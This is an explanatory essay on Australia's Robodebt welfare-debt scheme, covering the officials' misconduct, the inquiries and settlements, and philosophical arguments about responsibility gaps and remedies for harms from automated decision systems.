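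Schneider reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that letters arrived without a phone number or reasons, and that people had to find old payslips and bank statements. Some of the income in question dated back five years. In his case study of the scheme, Roger Clarke writes that recipients had to "prosecute their innocence". A whistleblower said that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department recovered debts by cutting current benefits and seizing tax refunds. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide.

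The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The higher figure may include people who were told they had debts but never paid them.

### What officials knew

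Before the scheme began, the department had evidence that averaging produced inaccurate debts. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). That figure includes differences of any size, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. A later pilot suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

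In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that debts based on averaged income might not comply with the law. Human Services responded by rewording its proposal. The version that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

By January 2017, journalists, welfare groups and the department's own staff were objecting in public, and Human Services paused the system to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials misled him about the 2014 advice. In April he concluded that the system followed the law, and it started up again.

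That year, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such rulings, so they helped only the people who had brought the cases. The scheme ended soon after the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

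### Inquiries and settlements up to 2026

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission also wrote that "elements of the tort of misfeasance in public office appear to exist". Misfeasance is, roughly, an official's knowing or reckless abuse of power. In 2024 the public service's regulator found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in total, but it could not punish those who had left.

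The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reopened the matter under a deputy after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

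It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. This finding does not mean that they did their jobs well.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions. Such inquiries can compel people to answer, and in return the law limits how courts may use the answers. Australians therefore probably learned far more about Robodebt than a trial would have revealed, but the limits made prosecution harder. ACOSS (2026), the national body for welfare charities, said the findings would be devastating to the people harmed.

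Compensation took almost as long. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and people received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put its value at A$548.5 million including costs.

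According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Recipients again had to come forward themselves, and anyone who missed the March 2026 registration deadline gets nothing from the new settlement.

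### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can influence it. A programmer who writes a faulty rule meets both conditions. But a neural network contains no written rule to check, and a machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that its manufacturer could not have predicted and its operator cannot prevent, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them. He considered it unrealistic to give up such machines, but thought that a society that keeps them faces a "responsibility gap" that existing ideas of blame cannot close.

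In 2007, Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, and its commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each such death, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

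"Responsibility" has several meanings in these arguments. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote the theory of meaningful human control, and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. Robodebt can be checked for each of them.

| Gap | What is missing | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly be blamed or punished | Officials knew of the legal advice, but much of the evidence against them was inadmissible |
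| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own part to those affected | Staff had to defend debts they could not check |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from the government | Officials misled the Ombudsman |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to act on it | Senior managers concentrated on the number of reviews and the savings |

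Giving the woman with the false debt an explanation would help with public accountability without identifying a culprit, while a conviction might identify a culprit without helping with public accountability.

### Replies to Matthias and Sparrow

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates such a gap. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding their reasons or imposing a penalty, and he argued that people can usually do at least one of these even when another makes no sense. He thought people could even direct some of these responses at machines, by correcting or restricting them. This is least convincing from the victim's side, because retraining a model may protect other people but is not an apology to someone already harmed.

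Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that machines like these rarely act alone. People give them goals, watch over them, and can stop or update them. If an adult takes a child along on a robbery, the child acts too, but the adult is in charge and bears the main responsibility. Similarly, the humans who supervise a machine remain responsible for what it does. It is then difficult to work out which humans are responsible and whether they had any real power over the machine.

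Others reply that people can be blamed for handing a decision to something they can't control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but he chose to drive. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued similarly in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide whether to build and release machines they don't understand. This answers Matthias when the risk was unreasonable. But if an organisation tested its system carefully and had good reason to use it, its choice was not wrong, and the argument gives no reason to blame anyone for a rare failure.

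Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots made fatal errors after the autopilot disconnected, and public accounts focused on those errors, even though automation had also left pilots with little practice in handling such situations.

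### Testing the arguments on Robodebt

Neither of Matthias's conditions for a responsibility gap was present. The rule divided annual income by 26, so anyone could predict what it would do to a person with uneven earnings, and officials showed they could stop it when they paused it in 2017. Nyholm's view fits better, because named people designed, supervised and restarted the scheme, so there were plenty of candidates for blame.

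Responsibility was spread thinly because of how the government was organised. Human Services ran the scheme, but Social Services had the expertise in welfare law. The tax office supplied the data without checking that every use of it was lawful. Morrison said ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*. The Ombudsman relied on what officials told him.

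Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than computers. A person who was lied to has a better excuse than one who did not ask. In Amsterdam, by contrast, one official clearly had the authority to end the welfare pilot, and he did so within months of seeing its results.

Elish's idea also applies, though she had operators in mind and the people closest to Robodebt were its recipients. Frontline staff did have to face angry callers about decisions they had not made. But when the Ombudsman raised averaging again in 2018, officials replied that they used it only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. By that reasoning, the woman with the false debt was to blame for it because she had not found her old payslips.

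### What survives for models that learn

Suppose the department had replaced averaging with a learned model that estimated people's fortnightly income, and that tests found it wrong in 2% of cases. If the department sent 500,000 demands, about 10,000 would be false. The official who approved the model could not have known which people would receive false demands, because nobody can predict every combination of facts the model responds to. But she would have known to expect about 10,000 of them. This is enough to make her responsible for deciding whether that many were acceptable, and for making it easy to challenge one.

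Matthias's argument therefore holds only for harms that reasonable testing would not have revealed, such as a failure that appears only after people change their behaviour in response to the system. Such harms do occur. As with the rare side effects of a well-tested medicine, there may be nobody to blame, but the injured person still deserves help.

It is also harder to prove what officials knew when the system is a learned model. Investigators could prove what officials knew about Robodebt because the legal advice was in writing and someone had removed the word "averaging" from a draft. If nobody tests a biased model, there is no similar record of the bias, and Rotterdam never used its script for detecting bias. An official who avoids testing can truthfully say she did not know, so a law that punishes only knowledge gives her a reason not to test. Courts and regulators should treat the failure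 to test as a fault in itself.

Learned systems also tend to involve more organisations. A city may buy a tool from a vendor that built it on another company's model, which was trained on data that strangers posted online. Each organisation may lack information that another holds.

### Comparing the remedies

Strict liability makes an organisation pay for the harm its system causes, whether or not it was careless. This avoids years of argument about who knew what. It can also make errors unprofitable when refunds alone would not. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 false demands for A$1,000 each, everyone pays, and 200 people then contest their debts and win. The agency refunds A$200,000 and keeps A$800,000. If it owed all 1,000 people a refund plus A$500, it would lose A$500,000. But someone would have to find the 800 who never complained, for example by checking a random sample of debts and reopening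 the rest if many turned out to be wrong.

Liability deters governments less than companies, because taxpayers pay. No official paid any of Robodebt's A$2.4 billion. Existing strict liability rules also tend not to cover the kind of harm Robodebt caused. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a false debt.

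A duty to explain and stop a system would apply earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Publishing the averaging rule would probably have been enough to discredit it, because any casual worker could have checked it against her own payslips. To judge a learned model, outsiders would also need its test results.

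The duty to stop needs a trigger set in advance, such as a pause whenever more than one in ten debts in a random sample are wrong. Otherwise, the people who promised the savings will decide whether to stop.

The government accepted 56 of the recommendations fully or in principle, but for automated decisions it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Its count appears to omit the 57th and last entry on the inquiry's list, which would make it harder to keep Cabinet documents secret. Robodebt began with a misleading Cabinet document. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

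Naming an accountable officer deals most directly with the problem of many hands. Australia already does this in finance, where banks must assign senior executives responsibility for particular parts of the business, and an executive who fails to take reasonable steps can be disqualified. A government department could name one person who must approve an automated system, certify that it is lawful and has been tested, and answer for it later. That person would need the power to switch the system off and direct access to the legal advice. Without these, the officer would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

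Accountability also requires someone to answer to. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, describes it as a practice in which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question it and impose penalties. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds that the purpose is to improve future behaviour. The Ombudsman was such a forum, but he had to rely on officials' honesty. The Royal Commission therefore proposed that officials be legally required to help him.

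Compensation without fault is the kindest remedy for victims. New Zealand has paid people injured in accidents this way since 1974, and in exchange they mostly give up the right to sue. A similar fund for automated decisions could have paid Robodebt's victims years earlier, and it is the only one of these remedies designed for harms nobody could have foreseen. But if it were the only remedy, an agency could treat false debts as a running cost. Victims also often want to know what happened and who did it. The second Robodebt settlement was much larger than the first partly because an inquiry had established this. A fund that ended people's right to sue should therefore still allow for an investigation.
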